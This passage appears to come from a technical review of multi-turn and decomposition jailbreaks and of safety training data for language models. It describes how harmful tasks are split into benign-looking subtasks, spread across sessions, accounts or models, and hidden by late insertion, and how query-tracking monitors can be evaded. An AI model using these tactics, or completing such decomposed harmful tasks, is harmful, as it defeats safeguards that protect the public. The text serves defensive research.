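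In the sample conversations, the fine-tuned models kept helping while the context was benign and refused only once it had become explicitly malicious. This is sensible, but it would not stop an attacker whose requests never become explicitly malicious. The utility tests consist of standard programming problems, so they can't show whether the models also refuse honest users who need the same subtasks. Other developers may find this hard to check. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such datasets, the training prompts are available only on request.

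DecompBench is a benchmark for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, designed its 253 tasks to meet four conditions:

- The whole task is harmful.
- It requires several dependent steps.
- Each step is benign in isolation.
- A weak model without safety training cannot complete the whole task.

They started from 101 hand-written plans, each a graph of steps and dependencies, and filled in the steps from a catalogue of 335 neutral actions such as querying a database. GPT-4o later split the finished tasks into six subtasks on average. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, each labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign when they saw them one at a time. (If the remaining 3% fell independently, about 17% of six-part tasks would contain at least one flagged subtask.)

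Six of the seven agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks. When Kothamasu and colleagues gave the agents the subtasks one by one and cleared the conversation history each time, the agents refused at least one subtask in only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks. They fully completed 42.7% to 68.3% of the decomposed tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in using the tools rather than refusals.

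The questions in the Brown study come from a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD). GPT-4.1 rewrote existing questions about hazardous knowledge to make them more dangerous. The researchers kept a question only if several strong models agreed on its answer, safety-trained models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met these criteria. The answer key relies on agreement between models instead of verified answers, so a few of its answers could be wrong.

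| Dataset | Size | Target sees the earlier parts? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCHA | 3,601 multi-turn prompts | Yes | Training and testing |
| DecompBench | 253 agent tasks | No, apart from changes to files and databases | Testing |
| BSD | 50 biology questions, plus cybersecurity | No | Testing attacks and monitors |
| Liao and colleagues | 600 goals, five sub-questions each | No | Testing |

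The sub-questions look more harmless in some of these datasets than in others. The eight models in Liao and colleagues' study answered about 90% of the sub-questions without any refusal. On the BSD biology questions, GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%. Decomposition still raised the attacker's score considerably on both models, so an attack can work even when the model refuses many of the sub-questions.

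### Signs of harmful intent inside the model

A model might detect that a conversation is becoming harmful even when it continues to comply. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for evidence of this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They generated conversations with Crescendo, ActorAttack (the earlier name of ActorBreaker) and X-Teaming, and recorded the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads text.

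For each model and generator, they took the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and benign conversations. This gave a direction in the space of hidden states, and they scored each new conversation by how far it lay along that direction. They then measured how reliably harmful conversations scored higher than benign ones.

The separation was weak in early turns and grew as the conversations progressed. It was strongest when the model had the full history, and generally weaker when the model saw only the latest message or the whole conversation was put into one message. Brown and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In Llama-3-8B, the hidden states for individual decomposed questions were mostly close to those for benign questions, and the more sub-questions the attacker used, the more benign each sub-question looked.

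Husieva and Alvarez also computed a direction from successful and failed attacks, as a rough stand-in for refusal, and found it only weakly aligned with the harmfulness directions. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not work by hiding harmfulness from the model. If that is right, fine-tuning might only have to connect the existing harmfulness signal to the decision to refuse. However, the finding is a correlation, and they did not alter the hidden states to see whether the replies changed.

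There are two further reasons for caution about decomposition. First, the three generators are designed to elicit a harmful reply, and Husieva and Alvarez acknowledge that later turns may state the harmful intent more openly. Second, the test makes the distinction fairly easy, since its harmful goals include breaching government servers while its benign ones include finding the Hollywood Walk of Fame. A score that separates those may partly reflect the topic, and it might not separate the fan from the forger.

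### Parts asked in separate sessions or of separate models

Training a model to judge whole conversations doesn't help if the attacker asks each question in a new chat, because the earlier questions are then missing from the model's context. The attacker can also use several models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) sent each subtask to the model best suited to it. Combinations of models produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than any of the models alone. They argue that even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to misuse without producing a malicious output.

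Liao and colleagues explain theoretically why good answers to permitted questions carry this risk. They compare the chance that a model's combined answers are harmful with the chance for answers drawn from an idealised version of its training data. For k sub-questions, the two chances differ by at most √(kΔ/2), where Δ is the model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers depart from that ideal. With five sub-questions and a Δ of 0.01, they differ by at most 16 percentage points. If the training data contains the scattered pieces of a harmful answer, a model that closely imitates the data will supply them.

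The bound is probably too loose to predict the risk from real models. Δ covers a whole answer, so an excess loss of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a Δ of 2. With five sub-questions, the bound is then 2.2, which is uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

Glukhov and colleagues examine how a guarantee against combined leakage would affect honest users. If the answers in separate sessions are independent in the required sense, the total leakage is at most the number of questions times the limit per question. A developer who wants to cap the total at 1.0 over ten questions can therefore allow 0.1 for each. If the worst possible question would leak 0.5, their proposed mechanism gives the model's answer only 20% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. Honest users would lose 80% of the value wherever the developer applied this mechanism. Other mechanisms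 could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any such guarantee also limits what honest users can learn.

A provider can instead keep a record of queries across sessions, using a monitoring system separate from the trained model. Brown and colleagues propose tracking each user's past queries and blocking users whose record suggests misuse. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same goal as a new one, then gave the new and retrieved questions together to a guard model. With five retrieved questions and Qwen3-8B as the guard, the system caught 74% of the harmful cases, and 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful.

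Retrieval became less reliable when the record contained similar questions with other purposes. In a test with 50,000 real user queries, the top result belonged to the right goal 95.7% of the time. Adding similar questions with other purposes reduced this to 77.2%. With further competing goals in the record, even the best retriever reached only 62.2% for questions from harmful goals. The system could also block an honest user by grouping unrelated questions into an apparently harmful plan, and it requires the provider to store and search private conversations. An attacker can avoid it altogether by spreading the questions across several accounts or companies.

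## How varied and realistic the synthetic dialogues are

Fine-tuning can help against attacks within a single conversation, but probably only to the extent that the training dialogues resemble the attacks the model will later face. A generator can write thousands of dialogues that all take the same approach, so a dataset's size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

### Measuring variety

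The usual measure of variety relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. For n messages from separate attempts at the same goal, with vectors e₁ to eₙ, the score is

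diversity = 1 − [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum covers every pair of messages once. If three attempts have pairwise cosines of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, the mean is 0.67 and the diversity is 0.33.

Ren and colleagues used this score to compare ActorBreaker with Crescendo and with Chain of Attack, another generator that builds on the target's replies. They ran each generator three times per goal.

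| Target model | Chain of Attack | Crescendo | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

These figures are easy to misread. The caption in the paper describes them as cosine similarities, which would make ActorBreaker the most repetitive of the three, but it also states that higher values mean greater diversity. The formula in an appendix settles the matter, because it subtracts the mean similarity from 1. (As printed, it also squares the vector lengths in the denominator. This is probably a misprint, and it makes no difference if every vector has length 1.)

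Rahman and colleagues compared the diversity of X-Teaming's and ActorBreaker's attacks. X-Teaming's attack plans scored 0.702 and ActorBreaker's scored 0.278, a lead of 153%. For the messages that the attacker then wrote, the scores were 0.466 and 0.288, a lead of 62%. The lead may have shrunk because plans that give the user different roles, such as a film director or a retired fire chief, can still produce similar questions. The scores are hard to compare across papers, since ActorBreaker's messages scored 0.288 here and at least 0.32 in the table above.

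Another weakness of embedding distance is that it rewards any difference, so an attacker that went off topic in a new way each time would score very well.

### Coverage of topics and the MultiBreak pipeline

*MultiBreak* measures how evenly a whole dataset's dialogues cover 26 categories of harm. It uses normalised entropy, which is 1 if every category has an equal share of the dialogues and 0 if one category has them all. A dataset divided equally among 13 of the 26 categories would score 0.79.

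| Dataset | Source of the user's messages | Dialogues | Distinct goals | Turns | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBreak | Fine-tuned open models | 10,389 | 2,665 | 2–6 | 0.942 |
| CoSafe | Prompted closed models | 1,400 | 961 | 3 | 0.843 |
| MHJ | People | 537 | 406 | 2–34 | 0.810 |
| SafeDialBench | Prompted closed models | 2,037 | 1,078 | 3–10 | 0.762 |
| Red Queen | Templates | 56,000 | 656 | 1, 3–5 | 0.680 |

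The count of distinct goals excludes near-duplicates identified by an embedding model. Excluding them leaves fewer than half of Red Queen's 1,400 harmful actions.

MultiBreak's developers began by merging 14 existing datasets, including MHJ and Red Queen. After filtering, they had 3,010 harmful goals and 2,201 dialogues, which they used to fine-tune three open models as attackers. They then repeated the following cycle:

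1. The attackers write three dialogues for each goal in the pool, with lengths drawn at random from two to six turns.
2. Several target models answer, and more than one judge scores the answers.
3. The pipeline accepts a dialogue if it succeeds for at least 75% of the target–judge pairs and stays close in meaning to its goal.
4. If the pairs disagree, another model rewrites the dialogue for a new test.
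5. Accepted dialogues join the attackers' training data, and their goals leave the pool.

The last step improves coverage by pushing the attackers towards goals they have not yet achieved. Step 3 works against coverage because some topics are easier to attack. Advice in regulated fields such as medicine and finance made up 8% of the original goals but 25% of the finished dialogues, while fraud fell from 20% to 9%. The entropy score changes little despite these shifts. Calculated over the nine broad categories for which the paper gives both sets of shares, it falls from 0.95 to 0.91.

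Coverage scores also don't measure variety in tactics or wording. A dataset made from a single template, filled in equally often with goals from all 26 categories, would score a perfect 1.

### People and models in the user's role

MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks) is the natural standard for judging realism because people wrote its 537 attacks in live conversations with models. Its longest dialogue has 34 turns, compared with at most six in MultiBreak, seven in X-Teaming's standard setting, and five in ActorBreaker's main tests.

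The human attackers also seem to have used a wider range of tactics. Rahman and colleagues argue that earlier generators use less varied strategies than human testers, and Ren and colleagues attribute the problem to stock techniques such as role-play and to fixed example dialogues. But MHJ's writers worked from a list of tactics, so it is not a sample of real misuse either.

Synthetic dialogues probably also differ from real ones in how persistent the user is. A person who meets a refusal can argue, rephrase or come back to the subject later, and a 34-turn attack gives them many chances to do so. Generators also retry, but ActorBreaker and X-Teaming both drop the failed attempts from the conversation before continuing it. Training data made from these conversations would therefore contain few examples of a user trying again after a refusal.

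*MultiBreak* compares the datasets by replaying them against five models, with one attempt per dialogue. MHJ had a higher ASR than CoSafe, SafeDialBench and Red Queen on all five models when Llama Guard was the judge, but on only three when GPT-4o-mini was. Human attacks may well be more effective than these older synthetic ones, though the size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge.

MultiBreak used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how natural dialogues from three sources sound. Red Queen, the only one of the three that fills in fixed templates, got the highest ratings, so a dialogue can evidently sound smooth without resembling human dialogue.

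The reason is probably how assistant models learn to write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) points out that assistant training favours complete, well-organised and error-free text. Real users make less effort, leaving out details, phrasing things oddly and revealing what they want a bit at a time. To imitate them, the researchers trained UserLM-8b to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's in 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. The model receives only a general description of what the user wants. The researchers compared it with assistant models told to act like users, avoid wordiness and make occasional typing errors.

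| Measure | People | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Overlap with the wording of the stated goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Stays in the user's role | – | 94.0% | 38.9% |
| Keeps to its goal when offered another | – | 94.7% | 71.0% |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, usually supplied one, as an assistant would. In the last test, the assistant suggested a different subject, and GPT-4o often went along with it. It also hardly ever ended a conversation at the right point. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on both the role test and the goal test, so a more capable assistant was not necessarily better at simulating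 a user.

These experiments involved ordinary users, so applying their findings to attackers is an inference. A plan and a judge's scores help keep attack generators on goal, but the generators have less to stop them from sounding like an assistant. If every attack in the training data is polished machine prose, the model may partly learn to refuse that style, and an attacker with the same goal who types carelessly could get through. A dataset's style may also come from a single attacker model, as it does in XGuard-Train and SafeMTData.

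A user language model might produce more realistic attacks if given a harmful goal instead of an ordinary one, but it would need supervision. Naous and colleagues had to add rules to control UserLM-8b's errors when they used it for whole conversations about coding and maths. The simulated user's behaviour can also change test results considerably. In those conversations, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 57.4% with UserLM-8b as the user and 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o as the user.

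### Long conversations and sudden harmful requests

Dialogues in SafeMTData and XGuard-Train average about five turns, and most move steadily towards the harmful goal. A real attacker might chat harmlessly for an hour and then ask for something dangerous. Ren and colleagues generated dialogues only in English, and they note that the people and things connected with a harmful goal may differ between cultures. Translating the English dialogues would not add the connections specific to other cultures.

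Work on detecting attacks offers some lessons in filling these gaps. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a separate classifier, not a chat model, on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. The researchers, who work at the security company Zscaler, found that existing datasets cluster around a few tactics. They therefore generated extra material, including two kinds of attack that are rare elsewhere:

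- **Sudden insertion:** one harmful message appears late in an otherwise harmless conversation.
- **Context narrowing:** after a harmless discussion, the user's last message asks the assistant to rework it into something harmful.

The training data also includes 4,657 conversations in which the user keeps rephrasing a request after a refusal, a behaviour that other generators tend to leave out.

The resulting mix of tactics is broader but still uneven. Half of the 48,339 training attacks disguise a request with a respectable purpose, a persona or a fictional setting, while sudden insertion accounts for 2% and context narrowing for 0.5%. Applying the entropy formula to the eight tactics in the training set gives a score of 0.70. The two rare tactics are more common in the test set, at 12% and 8%.

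Test conversations range from 2 to 102 turns and average 9.3, but Hu and colleagues count each message as a turn, so the average is fewer than five exchanges between user and assistant. The classifier reads only the last 24 messages, so the longest conversations test its detection of late attacks more than its memory of early ones.

### Benign dialogues matched to the attacks

If all the harmless examples are short, adding long attacks can teach a model to treat length itself as a bad sign. The same can happen with any other feature that separates the two groups but has little to do with harm. Ren and colleagues trained their model on two examples from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, for every attack dialogue. This helps the model stay useful, but few everyday conversations come near the subject of an attack, so the model could tell the groups apart largely by topic.

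A better safeguard is a benign dialogue that shares the attack's surface features. Hu and colleagues generated harmless conversations that grow more complex, change topic or run long, as attacks often do. Their experiments suggest that a classifier can mistake such conversations for attacks. A version of their classifier that used only a summary of each message, not its individual words, wrongly flagged 5.1% of safe conversations, compared with 2.8% for the full version. The researchers attribute the extra errors partly to harmless instructional conversations, which also build up step by step.

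The 2.8% figure is an average over 8,182 safe test conversations, only 666 of which were generated to match the structure or length of attacks. The error rate on those 666 could be much higher. At the extreme, if all of the roughly 230 false alarms fell on them, it would be 35%. Developers should therefore report results on matched dialogues separately.

Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, matched their harmful and benign conversations more closely. Their system, RECAST, is designed to predict harmful replies. They collected 5,000 attacks and made 5,000 benign conversations by rewriting the risky turns to be about safety. They also lengthened some conversations so that the two groups had similar lengths.

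In one of the test pairs, both users spend four turns asking how to prevent vehicle theft. At turn 5, one starts to assemble the answers into a list of weaknesses, while the other keeps asking about prevention. RECAST scored both conversations at 0.11 or lower through turn 4, then scored the one with the list at 0.85 and kept the other low. The topic and opening can't explain the difference because both conversations share them. The ticket seller and the forger described earlier would make a similar pair if the forger eventually asked for something revealing.

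Despite the similar lengths, false alarms were more common in longer conversations. RECAST raised false alarms in 5.3% of conversations with up to three turns and 19.3% of those with eight or more. Much of this increase may come from repeated checking, as the system can raise an alarm after every turn. If each turn carried an independent 1.8% risk of a false alarm, the total risk would be 5.3% over three turns and 13.5% over eight.

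Changing risky turns into safety-oriented ones may also introduce its own cue. If only the harmless versions mention prevention, an attacker just has to claim to be preventing harm, as Red Queen attacks do. Lin and colleagues include Red Queen attacks among their harmful examples, which should make the cue less reliable. The equivalent in safety fine-tuning would be to train the model to help in the benign conversation at the same point where it declines in the attack.

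### Stronger attacks and more robust models

Papers on attack generation often treat variety as valuable for training, but most of their evidence is about how strong the attacks are. Ren and colleagues found that sampling more actors for a goal led to more replies with the judge's top score for harm. Rahman and colleagues found that X-Teaming's attack success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with 40. In both cases, the more varied attack also had more attempts. If a batch of ten plans succeeds 70.7% of the time, at least one of four independent batches would succeed 99% of the time, even if the later plans were no more varied than the first. Real batches are not independent, since some goals are harder than others, but extra attempts could still account for much of the gain.

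Even a fair test showing that variety strengthens attacks would not show that it improves a model trained on them. The most direct evidence is from Rahman and colleagues, who report that models fine-tuned on 14,000 XGuard-Train dialogues were 28.3% better at resisting multi-turn attacks than models trained on SafeMTData. XGuard-Train is probably more varied, given the diversity scores of the two datasets' generators. But the 14,000 dialogues are also about eight times as many as in SafeMTData, and they come from a different attacker and different target models. Any of these differences could have contributed to the improvement.

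Ren and colleagues provide limited evidence on the effect of dataset size alone. Their own generator had an ASR of 78% against Llama-3-8B before training, 34% after training on 500 of their dialogues and 32% after training on 1,680. More than tripling the data from one generator lowered ASR by only two points. This fits the idea that new kinds of dialogue help more than additional ones of the same kind, though the training method may also have been close to its limit.

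A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one model on dialogues that use a single tactic and another on dialogues that use many, keeping the size of the training set, the harmful goals and the style of safe reply the same. Researchers would then attack both models with a generator that had contributed to neither training set. The detection and forecasting studies do not make this comparison, because they vary the classifier's design and leave the training data unchanged.

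## Where the safe reply goes in a training dialogue

A successful attack dialogue contains the replies that a developer wants the model to stop giving. To turn it into safety data, the developer must add at least one safe reply and decide at which turn to put it. This choice affects the point in a dialogue at which the model learns to stop answering, and which earlier requests it still answers.

### Three places for a refusal

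In the five-turn conversation sketched earlier, the user asks three ordinary questions, presses for more precision at turn 4, and at turn 5 asks the target to combine its answers. Suppose the target's reply at turn 4 already contains harmful detail, and someone who knew the user's goal would have become wary at turn 3. The developer could put a refusal at turn 3, 4 or 5.

| Refusal at | Replies before it | What the example teaches | Main weakness |
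|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 5, the last turn | Three ordinary, one harmful | Decline the final request, even after going too far | The model may still answer turn 4 |
| Turn 4, the first harmful reply | Three ordinary | Help until an answer would do harm, then stop | No practice at recovering from a mistake |
| Turn 3, the first sign of risk | Two ordinary | React to where the conversation is heading | Honest users may get refusals too |

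If the model first refuses at turn 5, the user already has the harmful detail from turn 4. Refusing at turn 3 is too early because an honest user could have sent the same three messages, as in the example of the ticket fan and the forger.

Singhania and colleagues found that conversations with an early refusal seldom led to a violation. This doesn't settle whether a refusal at turn 3 would help, because the question at that turn looks ordinary and the openings in their tests may have been blunt.

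### Which replies carry the training loss

The developer also has to choose which replies the model practises. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a dialogue of T turns is

L = − Σₜ wₜ log p(yₜ | cₜ)

where yₜ is the assistant's reply at turn t, and cₜ is everything before that reply, including the user's latest message. The weight wₜ is 1 if the reply counts towards the loss and 0 if it only provides context.

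If the refusal is at turn 5 and every weight is 1, training teaches the model to give the harmful reply at turn 4 as well as the refusal. Setting w₄ to 0 fixes this. Some developers might go further and put weight only on the refusal, but then all the training in answering ordinary questions has to come from other data.

If the refusal is at turn 4 and the three ordinary answers before it keep their full weight in the loss, the model is trained both to help and to refuse in the same conversation. But the refusal may count for very little. If each answer is 300 tokens long and the refusal is 40, the refusal makes up only 4% of the tokens in the loss.

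Another option is to expand a dialogue of T turns into T separate examples, where example t has cₜ as its input and yₜ as its target. The input to example 1 is a single message, while the input to example 5 is nine messages, five from the user and four from the assistant. For a model that processes text from left to right, the losses of the separate examples add up to the same total as one pass through the dialogue with every weight at 1, because no reply depends on the text after it. The results differ when the losses are averaged so that each example counts equally. The refusal at turn 4 then contributes a quarter of the loss from the first four turns instead of 4%. Separate examples can also take considerably more computation. If all turns are equally long, five examples contain 15 turns of text, compared with five in the original dialogue.

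Separate examples also keep each user message consistent with the assistant replies before it. If the developer replaces the harmful reply at turn 4 with a refusal inside a single dialogue, the user's message at turn 5 refers to details that the assistant no longer gave. With separate examples, example 4 can have the refusal as its target, while example 5 keeps the original harmful reply in its input and has its own refusal as the target.

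A developer who keeps the dialogue in one piece must handle those later turns another way. Cutting them off is simple, but the model then gets no training on users who persist after a refusal. Leaving them in place produces incoherent conversations. The most realistic solution is to have the attacker respond to the refusal and then add another safe reply, though this takes another round of generation.

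### The first harmful reply in SafeMTData

To build SafeMTData, Ren and colleagues use a judge model to find the turn at which the target first responds harmfully, and they insert a refusal there. In the conversation above, this rule leaves the answers to turns 1 to 3 unchanged and puts the refusal at turn 4.

This rule only requires the judge to assess what the assistant wrote, which is easier than guessing what the user intends. It also leaves ordinary answers unchanged. However, it does nothing against decomposition attacks, because they need no harmful reply.

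Placing the safe reply correctly depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses the harmful reply at turn 4 and flags the one at turn 5, the turn 4 reply stays in the dialogue as if it were acceptable. If that reply is also included in the loss, the model will learn to reproduce it.

The turn where the safe reply goes also depends on which model was attacked. SafeMTData used DeepSeek's chat model as the target, and a different model might have given harmful detail one turn earlier. If DeepSeek's answer at that earlier turn was safe, the training dialogue would present answering there as normal. This is probably a minor problem when the two models have similar weaknesses, but developers can avoid it by running the attack against the model they intend to train.

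A harmful reply can come before the last planned question. In describing the rule, Ren and colleagues don't specify whether the remaining questions then stay in the dialogue, or which of the assistant's replies count toward the training loss. Anyone reproducing the method would have to decide both, and different choices could produce noticeably different models from the same 1,680 dialogues.

### Latent-risk and direct-harm turns

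The defence in *Not All Turns Matter* also changes some replies before the first harmful one, without turning them into refusals. The researchers start from successful attacks by their own attacker model. For each earlier turn, they delete the user's message and the reply, then have the target model answer the unchanged final question again. If the new answer is safe, they call the deleted turn attack-critical, because the attack apparently depended on it.

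This test can make an irrelevant turn look critical by chance. If the target would answer the final question harmfully four times out of five, whatever came before, one in five irrelevant turns would look critical.

A guard model then checks the reply at each critical turn. The turn counts as latent-risk if the reply was harmless in isolation and as direct-harm if it was harmful. The last turn of every successful attack also counts as direct-harm. The researchers discard critical turns at which the target safely refused, because a refusal can't serve as an example of what to avoid.

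The attacker succeeded on 4,464 of 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, the same dataset that supplied seeds for XGuard-Train. This produced 2,248 latent-risk turns and 4,777 direct-harm turns. (By the researchers' definitions, the two groups could contain at most 6,992 turns, but the reported total is 7,025, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) There is about one latent-risk turn for every two successful attacks, so most conversations have few or no early replies to rewrite.

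At a latent-risk turn, the rewriting model still answers the question, but it leaves out details that would make later misuse easier and limits the answer to legitimate uses. It may name one or two ways someone could misuse the information. At a direct-harm turn, it refuses, briefly explains the risk and offers a safe alternative where appropriate. In the sketched conversation, turn 3 would get a more careful answer if it were attack-critical but harmless in itself, and turn 5 would get a refusal.

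Each rewritten reply becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair, with the original as the rejected answer. The input is the full conversation up to that point, so every selected turn is a separate example, as in the expansion described above. According to the paper, the training data from MUSE instead often turns risky intermediate replies into refusals.

For latent-risk turns, the rewriting model also receives the original harmful goal, but the model in training gets only three ordinary messages and a guarded reply. It can therefore only learn to be more guarded with that kind of question, whoever asks it. This inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, but the user may get a warning about a misuse they had never considered.

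#### Does the early data help?

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the latent-risk examples and attacked both versions. The table's percentages come from the paper. The counts are inferred from them, since every percentage matches a whole number of goals out of 159.

| Attack | Without latent-risk data | With latent-risk data | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 17.61% | 15.72% | 28 → 25 |
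| MUSE | 1.26% | 1.89% | 2 → 3 |
| The study's own attacker | 10.06% | 9.43% | 16 → 15 |
| Average | 9.64% | 9.01% | 46 → 43 of 477 |

The average ASR fell by only 0.63 percentage points, or three successes out of 477, and the ASR of the MUSE attack went up. The paper attributes the lower average to early intervention, but the standard error of each average is more than one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

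The direct-harm examples seem to account for nearly all of the drop in ASR. The model's average ASR across the three attacks was 62.19% before any of this training and 9.64% after training on the direct-harm examples alone. (The paper gives the first average as 58.63%, which doesn't match its figures for the separate attacks.)

Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret. Leaving out the latent-risk examples makes the training set about a third smaller, so the full version might have done better just because it had more data. A fairer comparison would replace the latent-risk turns with the same number of non-critical turns, rewritten in the same way. The ASR also measures only whether attacks succeed, so to show that the model intervened earlier, the researchers would have to report the turn at which its replies changed.

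They also argue that separating the two kinds of turn avoids over-refusal. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was 35.6% with the latent-risk data and 32.0% without it. That is mildly encouraging, but neither GPQA nor any other benchmark in the comparison measures whether a model refuses safe questions on sensitive topics. The cautious rewrites may well reduce over-refusal compared with outright refusals, but this experiment can't confirm it.

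### Returning to safety after partial compliance

Wherever the safe reply is placed in training, the model will sometimes start to give a harmful answer. Course correction means returning to safe behavior after that happens. The model can do this within one reply, by stopping partway through, or across turns, for example by refusing at turn 5 after giving harmful information at turn 4. Most research on course correction covers single replies.

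Ordinary safety data contains few replies that begin harmfully and then refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) explains that people writing example answers have no natural reason to write them this way. Reinforcement learning doesn't make up for this, because once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening in training and so is hardly ever penalised for continuing one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that the first word of refusal usually appears within the first 20 tokens of a reply.

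Longer refusals do not solve the problem either. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), the later tokens of a refusal teach the model little, and training mostly changes the start of the reply. This is because after an apology and a statement that it cannot help, even a model without safety training would probably keep refusing. A refusal at turn 4 therefore mainly teaches the model how to begin its reply to turn 4.

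In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how well models recover after starting a harmful reply. For each of 500 harmful requests, they began the model's reply with the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer. The model then continued the reply 20 times, for up to 32 tokens each, and another model counted the continuations that turned back towards safety. The researchers tested ten open models, six of which appear here.

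| Model | Corrected after 10 harmful tokens | Average over 10 to 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Instruct 8B | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85% | 85% |
| Llama2-Chat 7B | 67% | 62% |
| Zephyr 7B | 31% | 21% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17% | 18% |
| Vicuna v1.5 7B | 16% | 15% |

Model size evidently did not predict recovery, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 recovered far less often than the 7-billion-parameter version. The 32-token limit excludes models that add a warning only after finishing a harmful passage, but a correction that late would do little good.

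To teach the skill, Xu and colleagues built C2-Syn, a synthetic dataset of 750,000 preference pairs. They cut each of 50,000 harmful answers at four points, roughly a fifth, two fifths, three fifths and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a short phrase that signals a change of direction, and Llama2-Chat completed the correction. Together with a fully safe answer and the uncut harmful one, this gives six replies per request, ranked as follows:

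1. The fully safe reply
2. The four corrected replies, from the earliest correction to the latest
3. The harmful reply with no correction

Six replies make 15 pairs. In ten of them, even the preferred reply opens harmfully, but the rejected reply opens with the same text. DPO trains on the difference between the two replies, so the shared opening cancels out. Supervised fine-tuning on the same corrected reply would also teach the harmful opening, unless the developer left it out of the loss.

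Xu and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on these pairs with DPO. They report better course correction and more resistance to four existing jailbreak attacks, with no loss of general performance. *SAFER* (2025) applies a related idea to models that assess a request before answering it. Some of its preferred examples begin with part of a wrong safety judgement, then correct it and give a safe answer.

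#### Recovery at the next turn

A model might recover more easily at the start of a new turn than in the middle of a reply. Each assistant turn opens with a marker, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting this marker into a harmful reply reactivates the model's refusal behaviour. But the marker is not enough by itself, because the models in Salmani and Lewis's long conversations gave more and more unsafe replies even though each reply began with it.

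Teaching recovery across turns requires examples with a harmful assistant reply in the input and a safe reply as the target. The SafeMTData rule doesn't create any if the judge is accurate, because it places the refusal at the first harmful reply. The preference data in *Not All Turns Matter* should contain some. It has 313 more direct-harm turns than successful attacks, so in roughly 300 cases the target model replied harmfully at an earlier turn as well as at the last one. In those cases, the example for the last turn trains the model to refuse after a harmful reply. The paper does not test this recovery separately, and 300 examples out of 7,000 may be too few to make much difference.

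### Refusing, redirecting and answering in part

So far the safe reply has mostly been a refusal, but a bare refusal is only one option. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's August 2025 paper on a method used to train GPT-5, describes three kinds of reply:

- **Direct answer:** the model answers a harmless question in full.
- **Safe completion:** the model gives general guidance but leaves out operational detail.
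- **Refusal with redirection:** the model declines, briefly explains why and suggests a safe alternative.

In the five-turn conversation, the model would presumably answer turns 1 to 3 directly, give a safe completion at turn 4, and refuse and redirect at turn 5. OpenAI's policy also calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the requested information would otherwise be acceptable.

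The model first learns from example replies of all three kinds. Reinforcement learning then scores its own replies with the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. An alternative that serves the user's wider interests can count as helpful even if it doesn't do what the user asked. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a seriously unsafe reply earns nothing, however helpful it is.

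To use invented scores for turn 4, a fully detailed answer might get h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer with slightly too much detail, at h = 0.8 and s = 0.6, would get 0.48, and a general explanation, at h = 0.6 and s = 1, would get 0.6. Training would therefore favour the general explanation. If the reward depended only on whether the model refused correctly, the developer would have to decide in advance whether turn 4 deserved a refusal.

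OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training, using two models meant to be otherwise identical. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on malicious prompts overall. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, although the paper suggests these extra failures were probably less severe.

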